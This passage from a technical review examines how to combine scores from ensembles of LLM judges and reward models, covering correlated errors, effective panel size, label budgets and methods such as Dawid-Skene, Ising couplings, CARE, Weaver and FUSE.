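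On clean data, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, with a median increase of 0.9%. The average was also slightly better when the added errors were random and centred on the truth. Whether the geometric median is worth this small increase in error depends on how often judges fail in practice. On average, 0.59% of outputs were unreadable on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge's rate reached 33%. Users can recognize and drop unreadable outputs, so the geometric median is more useful against faulty scores that look valid.

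The geometric median also works only if most of the judges are sound on the response in question. If each of three judges fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail together on about 22% of responses. An error shared by most of the judges causes the same problem, because it pulls the median towards the error.

### What a few hundred labels buy

With labels, a user can measure accuracy by counting. If a model is right on a fraction $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen labelled items, the standard error is

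$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% measured on 250 labeled items, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 1,540 items.

The same 250 items can be used to test every model in the ensemble. This also makes comparisons between models more precise, because errors that two models share cancel out. For two models with accuracies of 80% and 75%, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points if their errors are independent, but 2.4 points if they disagree on only 15% of items.

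More detailed estimates require many more labels. Ten topics need ten times as many, or 2,500, unless a trained model can pool information across topics. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 250 right responses, and if only 20% of responses are right, the user has to label about 1,250 to find them.

Estimates from unlabelled data can be just as precise when their assumptions hold. At the earlier rates of about three to 26 unlabelled responses per label, matching the precision of 250 labels takes between 750 and 6,500 unlabelled responses. The better reason to buy labels is that counting errors on labelled items does not assume the models err independently, and it reveals shared errors directly. If every model is wrong on the same 5% of items, a sample of 250 should contain about 12 such cases, which the user can read.

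### Whether to keep the weak judges

Li argues against using labels to pick only the best few judges when the aim is a trustworthy probability as well as a verdict. In theory, if the judges' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, an extra judge can never make the best possible prediction worse. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because its votes can be counted in reverse.

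Li tested the idea on four sets of response pairs with known answers.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Loss, all judges | Loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. Li used half of each set to estimate the judges' accuracies, combine their votes with log-odds weights and fit a three-parameter curve that corrects overconfident probabilities. Li then measured the loss on the other half. In tests with fewer labels, the loss on JudgeBench fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300.

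These losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.006 means the method typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.4%. Li also reports that fitting the curve raises the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. The curve's only input is the share of votes for one of the responses, so it gives the same answer for any two pairs with the same share. It is unlikely to be right every time unless nearly all the correct answers were coded the same way, such as "first response". In that case the curve could succeed by always giving that answer, and the small differences between the full and reduced panels would be weak evidence about the judges.

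The results before this correction do not have the same problem, and they support dropping judges. On JudgeBench, the weighted vote was right 73.9% of the time with all 38 judges and 80.3% with the best three. The weights are calculated as if the judges' errors were independent, which probably gives groups of similar weak judges too much influence. In Li's simulations of 30 judges with an average accuracy of 70%, the advantage of keeping every judge over the better of two pruning rules was largest, at 3.2 percentage points, when the judges were nearly equally accurate. It almost vanished when their accuracies varied widely.

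Weak judges therefore seem worth keeping when they add something new and their biases are stable enough to learn. Li recommends reviewing any judge whose verdicts are readable less than 90% of the time, and dropping it if the figure is around 70% or lower, or if its accuracy is more than two standard errors below 50%. With 250 labels, the accuracy test would remove a judge measured at 43% but not one at 45%.

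The number of labels also limits how complex the rule for combining votes can be. Five judges can produce 32 patterns of yes-or-no votes, so 250 labels give about eight examples of each on average. With 33 judges, there are more than 8 billion patterns. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) finds that on real benchmarks, simple combinations and reliability weights often capture most of the useful signal, although many of the differences are small. In controlled tests, full tables of vote patterns became valuable once most patterns had enough examples.

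### When the anchor is wrong too

Human labels contain mistakes. If 10% of them are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will agree with only 74% of them. Developers often use a stronger reward model as the anchor instead, because it is cheaper than human labeling. Afrin and Shihab show that errors in such an anchor distort the accuracy estimates in a particular way.

In the earlier notation, a model's score with its offset removed is $s_k=q+e_k$, quality plus error. Let the anchor's score be $t=q+\eta$, where $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ and is unrelated to the models' errors. The user measures model $k$'s error as $s_k-t=e_k-\eta$. For any two models,

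$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta,\;e_k-\eta)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,\eta)-\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,e_k)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)+\tau^2$$

The two middle terms are zero by assumption. Every variance and covariance therefore rises by $\tau^2$, exactly as if the models shared an additional error. Suppose five models have independent errors with variance 1, and $\tau^2=0.5$. The user would measure a correlation of one third between their errors instead of the true value of zero, and an error variance of 0.7 for their average instead of 0.2. The models' disagreement does not change, as with any error common to all of them.

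An anchor that shares the ensemble's errors has the opposite effect. If every model's error is $c+u_k$ and the anchor's error is also $c$, then $s_k-t=u_k$ and the shared error cancels. A held-out reward model trained on similar preferences may therefore hide the error the user is looking for.

A second anchor can remove the first kind of distortion. Let the anchors' errors be $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. Measure one model against the first anchor and the other against the second:

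$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta_1,\;e_k-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,\eta_2)-\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,e_k)+\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)$$

The last three terms are zero, so neither anchor's variance appears. Setting $j=k$ gives a model's own error variance. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the ensemble average was 0.625. With $\tau^2=1$, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

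It is hard to find two anchors with unrelated errors. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing different kinds of anchor, such as an exact answer check and a held-out judge. They found that scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that each measured quality plus unrelated noise should correlate positively, so at least one of these models was probably a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

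Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor identity into a guarantee on how much quality a user could lose by choosing the response with the best ensemble score. It starts from a sample of $m$ prompts with two responses each. Comparing the responses within a pair removes the offsets, and the two anchors give an estimate $\hat v$ of the ensemble's error variance. To allow for sampling error, the guarantee adds a correction. For scores between 0 and 1 and a 2.5% chance of failure, the upper limit on the variance is

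$$\hat v+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.025)}{2m}}$$

They tested it on GSM8K, using an exact answer check as the first anchor and a held-out reward model as the second. With 80 pairs, the correction was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, the guaranteed limit on the loss in quality was no tighter than the full length of the scale.

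Shrinking the correction to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The formula assumes the widest spread the scale permits, so a method that used the observed spread might need far fewer. An exact answer check could easily supply 100,000 pairs, but a user with such a check needs reward models less. For open-ended writing, with two people as the anchors, the same number of pairs would take 400,000 human ratings, and their errors would still have to be unrelated to each other's.

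## How far reward models' errors are shared, and whether that can be modelled

The optimists' formulas require independent errors, and even plain averaging of five reward models gains little if they make the same mistakes. Measuring how much the mistakes overlap requires correct answers as well as scores. Most measurements so far cover language models that answer questions or act as judges. Far fewer cover trained reward models, and the one direct audit of them is hard to interpret.

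### What correlation costs an average

Suppose $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $r$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\,r\sigma^2}{J^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

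$J_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of models, is the number of independent models whose average would be as noisy as the ensemble's. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people on one street than from interviewing ten people in ten towns.

| Average error correlation | Effective number, 5 models | Effective number, 33 models | Limit with unlimited models |
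|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 33 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit is $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.4, the 28 extra models add about half a model's worth of information.

This effective number assumes that all models are weighted equally, and a different weighting can raise it. Suppose an ensemble has three copies of one model and a fourth model that errs independently. The average correlation over the six pairs is 0.5, so the effective number is 1.6. Splitting half the weight among the copies and giving the other half to the fourth model raises it to 2. Modelling the dependence can therefore still help when the effective number is low.

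### Measurements on language models and judges

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025), used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HuggingFace the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On Helm it was 60%, compared with 33%.

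Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The measure also has no direct counterpart for yes-or-no votes, since two verifiers that are both wrong about a response must agree. The pattern of which pairs agree most does transfer to reward models. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but accuracy had a large effect. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two average models from different companies and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

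Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They measure similarity by

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, computed from the probabilities they assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. When $\kappa$ is zero, the models agree no more than their accuracies explain. For yes-or-no votes from two equally accurate models, $\kappa$ equals the error correlation $r$ used in the effective number.

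In one experiment, nine prompted judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

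Unlike those two studies, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a panel's combined verdict, using nine prompted judges from seven companies. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Two similar data sets gave 2.3 and 2.5. On 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models with definite right answers, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates.

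Errors can be correlated without shared biases, because even unrelated judges tend to fail on the same hard items. To test this, the study shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, at which the nine judges would be worth about six independent ones. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap. Some items may still be hard for language models in ways that people do not notice, but that kind of difficulty would be the same thing as shared error.

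Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated (0.39 on average) than judges from the same company (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9, and so did asking the judges to reason step by step before answering.

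### The audit of trained reward models

Afrin and Shihab directly examined a panel of four trained reward models: two checkpoints based on DeBERTa (an older, smaller language model), one model based on Gemma-2B and one based on Mistral-7B. The four were equivalent to 1.56 independent models on responses from one small generator and 1.49 on responses from another. Pairs of DeBERTa checkpoints were equivalent to between 1.09 and 1.16 independent models.

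These figures look even worse than those for prompted judges, but they depend on the anchor. Afrin and Shihab had no correct answers for this audit, so they measured errors against a held-out reward model from the Llama family. Random noise in such an anchor looks like shared error, as explained earlier, and their formulas show how much of it would be needed to explain the result. If the four reward models' errors were completely independent with average variance $v$, and the anchor's noise had variance $\tau^2$, the measured effective number would be

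$$\frac{4\,(v+\tau^2)}{v+4\tau^2}$$

This equals 1.56 when $\tau^2$ is 1.09 times $v$, and 1.49 when it is 1.28 times $v$. The whole result could therefore arise even if the reward models' errors were independent, provided the anchor was slightly noisier than the models it checks. Errors that the anchor shares with the models would bias the figures the other way, so the audit is compatible with almost any degree of overlap in the models' errors.

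Better evidence comes from questions with exact answers. Lee and colleagues plotted the correlations between the verifiers in the data behind Weaver, a mix of reward models and prompted judges, and found that they are not conditionally independent, even after accounting for whether each response was correct. Reward models therefore seem to share errors to some extent, especially when they start from the same pretrained model. Getting a reliable effective number for trained reward models alone would require repeating the nine-judge study with reward models and questions that have exact answers.

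### Groups of dependent models

If errors are correlated, the statistical model can include the correlation. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) does this by sorting classifiers into groups. Each group has its own hidden yes-or-no variable, an imperfect version of the truth, and the outputs of the group's members are noisy copies of that variable. Reward models trained on the same preference data might fit this description, with the hidden variable standing for the verdict they learn from that data.

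Two verifiers from different groups are independent once the truth is fixed, and two from the same group are independent once their hidden variable is fixed. The covariance of their votes is then a product in either case, but of different numbers:

$$q_{ij}=\begin{cases}u_iu_j & \text{different groups}\\ t_it_j & \text{same group}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_i$ measures how closely verifier $i$ follows the truth and $t_i$ how closely it follows its group's variable. If there were no groups, any four verifiers would satisfy $q_{ij}q_{kl}=q_{il}q_{kj}$, because both sides would equal $u_iu_ju_ku_l$. Jaffe and colleagues therefore give each pair a score that adds up the departures from this equality:

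$$s_{ij}=\sum_{k,l\neq i,j}\big|\,q_{ij}\,q_{kl}-q_{il}\,q_{kj}\,\big|$$

In the earlier example, B and C always vote alike and are right 70% of the time, while A, D and E are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The pair B and C scores 1.81 and each of the other nine pairs scores 0.60, so the copies can be identified without any labels. Without E, B and C score 0.60, but so do A and D. This is the same ambiguity as before, because four models are too few to show which pair shares its errors.

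After finding the groups, the method applies the independence formulas twice. It first estimates each group's hidden variable from the members' votes, then treats these hidden variables as the voters. The second stage needs at least three groups for the same reason the original formula needs three verifiers.

The method had lower error rates than majority voting or weights that assumed independence on data from a public competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA. Laboratories around the world contributed about 100 classifiers, each applied to more than 100,000 cases. On three data sets, the average of the method's two error rates was 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for weights that assumed independence and 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3% for majority voting. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method nearly matched the best possible rule when the dependent group had six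 members or fewer, but it often failed to identify larger groups.

Balasubramanian and colleagues object that language-model judges do not fall into separate groups. A judge may share an architecture with one model, training data with another and a prompt template with a third. The nine-judge study supports this objection, since it found correlations between judges from different companies.

A deeper limitation is that the model is not identifiable in general. If all verifiers belong to a single group, every covariance is $t_it_j$, every departure is zero, and the data look exactly like those from independent verifiers. Jaffe and colleagues note that a single group whose hidden variable equals the truth is Dawid and Skene's model. We therefore cannot tell from the votes whether the hidden variable is the truth or a poor approximation of it.

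### Couplings between pairs

Balasubramanian and colleagues allow any pair of judges to depend on each other. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Let $x_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ approves a response and 0 if it does not. For responses of true class $y$, right or wrong, the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(y)}_j x_j+\sum_{j<k}W^{(y)}_{jk}\,x_jx_k\Big)$$

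The number $h_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ approves. The coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ approve together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. If the judges are independent, every coupling is zero.

Comparing the two classes by Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a response is right:

$$\text{constant}+\sum_j\big(h^{(1)}_j-h^{(0)}_j\big)x_j+\sum_{j<k}\big(W^{(1)}_{jk}-W^{(0)}_{jk}\big)x_jx_k$$

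If the couplings are the same for right and wrong responses, the last sum disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote, though its weights differ from those derived by assuming independence. If the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about correctness, and no weighted vote can use all of that evidence.

The team tested both versions with six prompted judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted both by EM without labels. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct.

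| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising, same couplings for both classes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising, separate couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Modelling dependence added seven or eight points to the weighted vote, several times what the weights had added to a simple majority. The nine-judge study is less encouraging. Across four data sets, Dawid and Skene's method scored between 1.3 points below majority voting and 0.8 points above it. Weights based on the measured error correlations, which required labels, recovered 21% of the shortfall relative to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another set. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they modelled dependence differently and used different tasks, but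 the Ising gains need to be replicated.

It is also unclear when the votes alone determine the Ising model's parameters. With separate couplings, five judges require 31 parameters and their votes supply 31 independent numbers, which leaves none to test the fit. Six judges require 43 parameters and supply 63 numbers. Having enough numbers is necessary but does not guarantee a unique answer, because two judges' agreement can be explained by a coupling between them or by the hidden truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues assume in their theory that the true parameters are known, and leave open when fitting by EM leads to the right rule.

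### Why more judges may not help

By the same team's theorem about large panels, described earlier, a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges are added. The theorem uses a special case of the Ising model in which each judge's vote tends to match the panel's majority. When this tendency is strong enough, nearly all the judges vote the same way.

Suppose half the responses are right, and the judges tend strongly to vote together on right responses but only weakly on wrong ones. About 30% of the judges approve a wrong response. On four-fifths of the right responses, 93% of the judges approve, and on the other fifth only 7% do. Each judge still beats chance, approving about 76% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones.

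A rule that assumes independence knows only the 76% and the 30%. When 7% of the judges approve, that is much closer to 30% than to 76%, so the rule rejects the response with great confidence, and it is wrong every time. In general, if a share $\pi$ of responses is right and the panel swings towards approval on a share $p$ of those, the error rate tends to

$$\pi\,(1-p)$$

as the number of judges grows. Here that is $0.5\times0.2=10\%$. The rule that avoids these errors accepts responses with about 93% or 7% approval and rejects those with about 30%.

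That better rule is hard to learn from votes. With many judges, unlabelled responses would form three visible clusters, with 40% getting high approval, 50% moderate approval and 10% almost none. The votes don't show that the responses in the low-approval cluster are right, because the votes would look the same if those responses were wrong. The Ising model links that cluster to right responses through its assumed form, which treats the two near-unanimous states as parts of one class. A few labels from the low-approval cluster would show whether its responses are right.

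### Separating quality from confounders

Judges may also be correlated because they all respond to some feature other than quality, such as length. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a hidden factor with a weak effect on every judge produces nearly the same votes as a set of pairwise couplings, so the Ising model covers this case approximately. CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, represents such factors explicitly and tries to remove their effect.

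One version of CARE works on scores that are roughly normally distributed. It starts from the inverse of their covariance matrix, in which an entry is zero if two judges are unrelated once all other judges and factors are accounted for. Hidden factors fill in this matrix, so CARE splits it into two parts:

$$\Theta=S-L$$

The matrix $S$ is sparse (mostly zeros) and records direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few factors generate all of it. CARE fits both matrices to the data and keeps them simple by penalizing the non-zero entries of $S$ and the number and strength of the factors in $L$. It then extracts the factors from $L$ as eigenvectors, treats the strongest as quality, and scores each response by it.

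The proof that this recovers the factors requires their loadings to be perpendicular, meaning that if each judge's loading on quality is multiplied by its loading on the confounder, the products sum to zero across all judges. Any competent judge has a positive loading on quality, so the sum can be zero only if some judges reward the confounder and others penalize it. If every judge favours longer responses, all the products are positive, the strongest factor is a blend of quality and length, and CARE's score retains part of the bias. Small departures from the condition cause only small errors, but a length bias common to all judges is a large one.

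CARE's other version does not need perpendicular loadings. It treats quality and the confounder as binary variables, so there are four kinds of response. It then looks for three groups of judges that are independent once both variables are fixed. The third moments across the groups determine the average scores for each kind of response. The user still has to decide which kinds count as good, and CARE again relies on the strongest shared factor.

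Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 prompted judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on six data sets with numerical ratings and six with classifications or preferences. On the six with numerical ratings, the factor version had a lower average error than every alternative. The paper's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback relative to a majority vote. Relative to a plain average, the reduction was 9% on UltraFeedback and ranged from 5% to 33% across the six rating data sets.

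| Accuracy | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE, factors | CARE, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (Reddit preferences) | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

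The three-group version beats the plain average on all six datasets, by 1 to 13 points. The factor version does worse than the plain average on three of them, by as much as 9 points on SHP. Dawid and Skene's method falls to near chance on both PKU datasets, where the plain average does well. One would expect this failure if many judges shared an error.

The recovered confounders are partly interpretable. The strongest factor after quality correlated at 0.49 with review length on a set of peer reviews, but at only 0.12 with length on the PKU safety data. Neither correlation shows that the factor is a bias, since a longer review may well be a better one. The fake-citation test mentioned earlier is more informative. Adding the citation moved CARE's combined score by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for the plain average, so CARE removed some, but not most, of the shared error.

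All of these judges were prompted language models. Afrin and Shihab's earlier comparison used trained reward models on 120 mathematics problems. CARE picked a correct answer for 11 problems, the plain average for 12, and weights fitted to the measured error covariances for 13. The test was too weak to separate these rules, so it doesn't show whether CARE's gains carry over to reward models.

### Testing for dependence without labels

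It would help to know in advance whether the errors are independent. FUSE, Lee and colleagues' method for combining verifiers without labels, includes a test for this. If every three verifiers err independently, the earlier formulas give the covariance of two verifiers as $q_{ij}=u_iu_j$ and the third moment of three as $T_{ijk}=\alpha\,u_iu_ju_k$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T_{ijk}}{q_{ij}}=\alpha\,u_k$$

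The right side does not depend on $i$ or $j$, so for any verifier $k$, the ratio should be the same whichever two others the user picks. FUSE computes the variance of the ratio across pairs for each $k$ and adds up these variances. If the total is above zero by more than sampling noise can explain, some verifiers share errors. The test needs at least four verifiers, because with three there is only one pair for each $k$.

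Suppose the ensemble consists of A, D and the two copies B and C, and 20% of responses are right. With D as verifier $k$, the ratio is 0.72 for A and B and for A and C, but 0.08 for B and C, so the test detects the copies.

Suppose that half the responses are right. All three ratios become zero, and so does the variance, even though B and C are still copies, because third moments measure lopsidedness and these votes have none. The same happens whenever a user compares pairs of responses in random order. Swapping the two responses reverses every vote, so each combination of votes is as common as its opposite and all third moments are zero, whatever errors the models share. The test is therefore useless for shuffled comparisons, which are the natural data for reward models. Jaffe and colleagues' pair scores avoid this problem because they use only covariances.

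FUSE uses the statistic mainly to choose the thresholds that turn scores into votes, picking the thresholds that minimize it. A low value after this search is weak evidence of independence, because the search may have found thresholds at which the dependence is hard to detect.

If every model judges how a response looks, the decoy described earlier, no choice of threshold helps. Every formula in the test still holds with appearance in place of truth, so the ratio is constant and the test gives zero. Lee and colleagues claim only that a large value reveals a violation, not that a small value rules one out.

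If we add one model that ignores looks and judges correctness, all the models still pass the test, because the new model's vote is independent of the others' given how a response looks. If we add a second such model, they fail. Suppose both new models are right 80% of the time, and looks match correctness for 75% of responses, as before. When half the responses are right, the average product of votes is 0.36 between the two new models, 0.64 between two models that judge looks, and 0.24 between one of each. Independence would require $0.36\times0.64$ to equal $0.24^2$, but the first is 0.23 and the second is 0.06.

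The votes now show that the reward models fall into two groups, but not which group tracks correctness. A user can find out with few labels by labelling responses on which the groups disagree. When both newly added models disagree with a clear verdict based on appearance, they are right about 84% of the time, so ten labels on such responses would usually be enough to tell.

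## Whether estimated weights beat a plain average

Estimated weights are worth having only if they pick better responses than an equal-weight average does. Few researchers have tested this on trained reward models. The main evidence comes from Weaver and FUSE, which share most of their data. Afrin and Shihab's audit of five reward models includes a smaller test.

### What perfect labels would add

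Saad-Falcon and colleagues first measured how much weighting could help if labels were readily available. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from late 2024, wrote 100 responses to each question in several benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro have exam questions on many subjects. A selection rule picks one of the 100 responses to each question, and its accuracy is the share of questions for which it picks a correct response.

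When every response had a correct label, fitted weights beat the equal-weight average of the 33 verifiers by 7.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 11.2. Averaging only the best few verifiers, chosen using the labels, gained 3.6 points, so almost half of the benefit came from leaving out weak verifiers. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team fitted and tested both methods on the same responses.

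Fitting weights directly to a few labels does not work nearly as well. With labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of the fitted rules fell by 20.1% on average, which more than cancelled the gain. A logistic regression on 33 verifiers has 34 parameters, but 1% of a benchmark is only five to ten questions.

### How Weaver finds its weights

Weaver estimates the verifiers' hit rates from the unlabelled votes and uses its few labels for simpler tasks. It rescales each verifier's scores to between 0 and 1, then uses the labelled responses to choose a threshold for turning scores into votes. It also drops verifiers that approve nearly everything or nearly nothing. For example, if between 20% and 80% of responses are right, it drops every verifier whose approval rate is outside that range.

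Weaver relies on two kinds of equation, where $d$ is again the share of right responses and $\psi_i$ and $\eta_i$ are verifier $i$'s sensitivity and specificity:

$$P(i\text{ approves})=d\,\psi_i+(1-d)(1-\eta_i)$$

$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both approve})=d\,\psi_i\psi_j+(1-d)(1-\eta_i)(1-\eta_j)$$

The first equation always holds, and the second holds only if the two verifiers err independently. Weaver computes the left sides from the votes, takes $d$ from the labelled questions, and fits the hit rates by minimizing the squared differences between the two sides. Before any are dropped, the 33 verifiers give 561 equations for 66 hit rates. Weaver then combines all the votes by Bayes' rule, as if they were independent, and returns the response most likely to be right.

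The equations need a good value of $d$, because it can't be worked out from approval rates and pairwise agreement. In the earlier example of verifiers A, B and C, 20% of responses were right. If the estimate from the labelled questions were 35%, the equations would still fit the votes perfectly, but B would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.97 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.9. This error can change which response wins. Under the true hit rates, a response that only A and C approve is more likely to be right than one that only B approves, but the mistaken hit rates reverse that order.

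An estimate of $d$ from six labelled questions has a standard error of about 15 points because Llama's accuracy varies so much between questions. On 37% of the GPQA questions, fewer than a tenth of its responses were right, and on 21%, more than nine-tenths were.

How the votes are prepared matters as much as the weights. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Weaver averaged 79.0% over the four benchmarks. Labels for 1% of the data raised this to 84.5%, labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%, and more labels made no difference. Another of the team's tables already gives 87.5% at 1%, so it is unclear whether the extra labels help. In a separate test, dropping verifiers with extreme approval rates raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%, and nearly all of the gain came from GPQA.

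Thresholding scores into votes also hurt performance. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with labels, those using raw scores beat those using votes by 3 to 6 points on all five benchmarks they tried.

### Which average Weaver beat

Weaver averages 87.7% accuracy over four benchmarks. Taking the first response gives 68.4%, and taking the most common final answer gives 72.2%. A perfect selection rule would reach only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the 100 responses is correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single response.

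The same comparison gives an equal-weight average 69.1%, 18.6 points below Weaver. This gap overstates the benefit of weighting, because the average uses ten reward models chosen for their rank on a public leaderboard, while Weaver starts from all 33 verifiers. When Lee and colleagues recalculated the average with the full set, it reached a mean of 83.0% (92.4% on MATH500, 60.1% on GPQA, 92.4% on MMLU and 87.0% on MMLU Pro).

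They also ran Weaver's published code and found several typographical errors in the original tables. Weaver's accuracy on GPQA was 66.4%, not the 72.1% in the headline table, which labels the questions as GPQA Diamond, a harder subset. One of Weaver's appendix tables also gives 66.4%. With that correction, Weaver's mean is 86.2%, just below o3-mini, and its advantage over the equal-weight average falls from 18.6 points to 3.2.

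An advantage of that size depends on the preparation steps. If Weaver had kept all 33 verifiers or used the fixed threshold, it would have done worse than the equal-weight average of all 33.

Running the whole panel on every response also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

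### FUSE, step by step

FUSE, which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, uses no labels. It can run on a batch of questions or on one question at a time, and has four steps.

1. It chooses a threshold for each verifier by minimizing the dependence statistic described earlier, adjusting one threshold at a time.
2. It applies Jaffe and colleagues' formulas to the votes to estimate each verifier's hit rates and the share of right responses. It then drops any verifier with an estimated balanced accuracy below one half.
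3. For every set of three verifiers, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a response is right given their three votes. It averages these probabilities over all the sets, of which 33 verifiers would form 5,456.
4. It treats the averaged probabilities as provisional labels and uses them to fit a logistic regression on the verifiers' original scores. The response with the highest predicted probability wins.

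The third step limits the damage from shared errors. Suppose 33 verifiers are each 70% accurate, always vote alike, and approve a response. If right and wrong responses are equally common, the response has a 70% chance of being right. Treating all 33 votes as independent would put the odds at more than a trillion to one. Treating only three votes as independent gives 93%, and so does averaging over all sets of three. That is still too high, but other evidence can outweigh it. However, this step makes FUSE underconfident when many verifiers are independent.

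The fourth step recovers some of the detail that thresholding discards. Let $\hat p_n$ be the estimated probability that response $n$ is right, and let $f_\theta(n)$ be +1 if the regression with parameters $\theta$ accepts the response and −1 if it rejects it. FUSE chooses the parameters that maximize

$$\sum_n(2\hat p_n-1)\,f_\theta(n)$$

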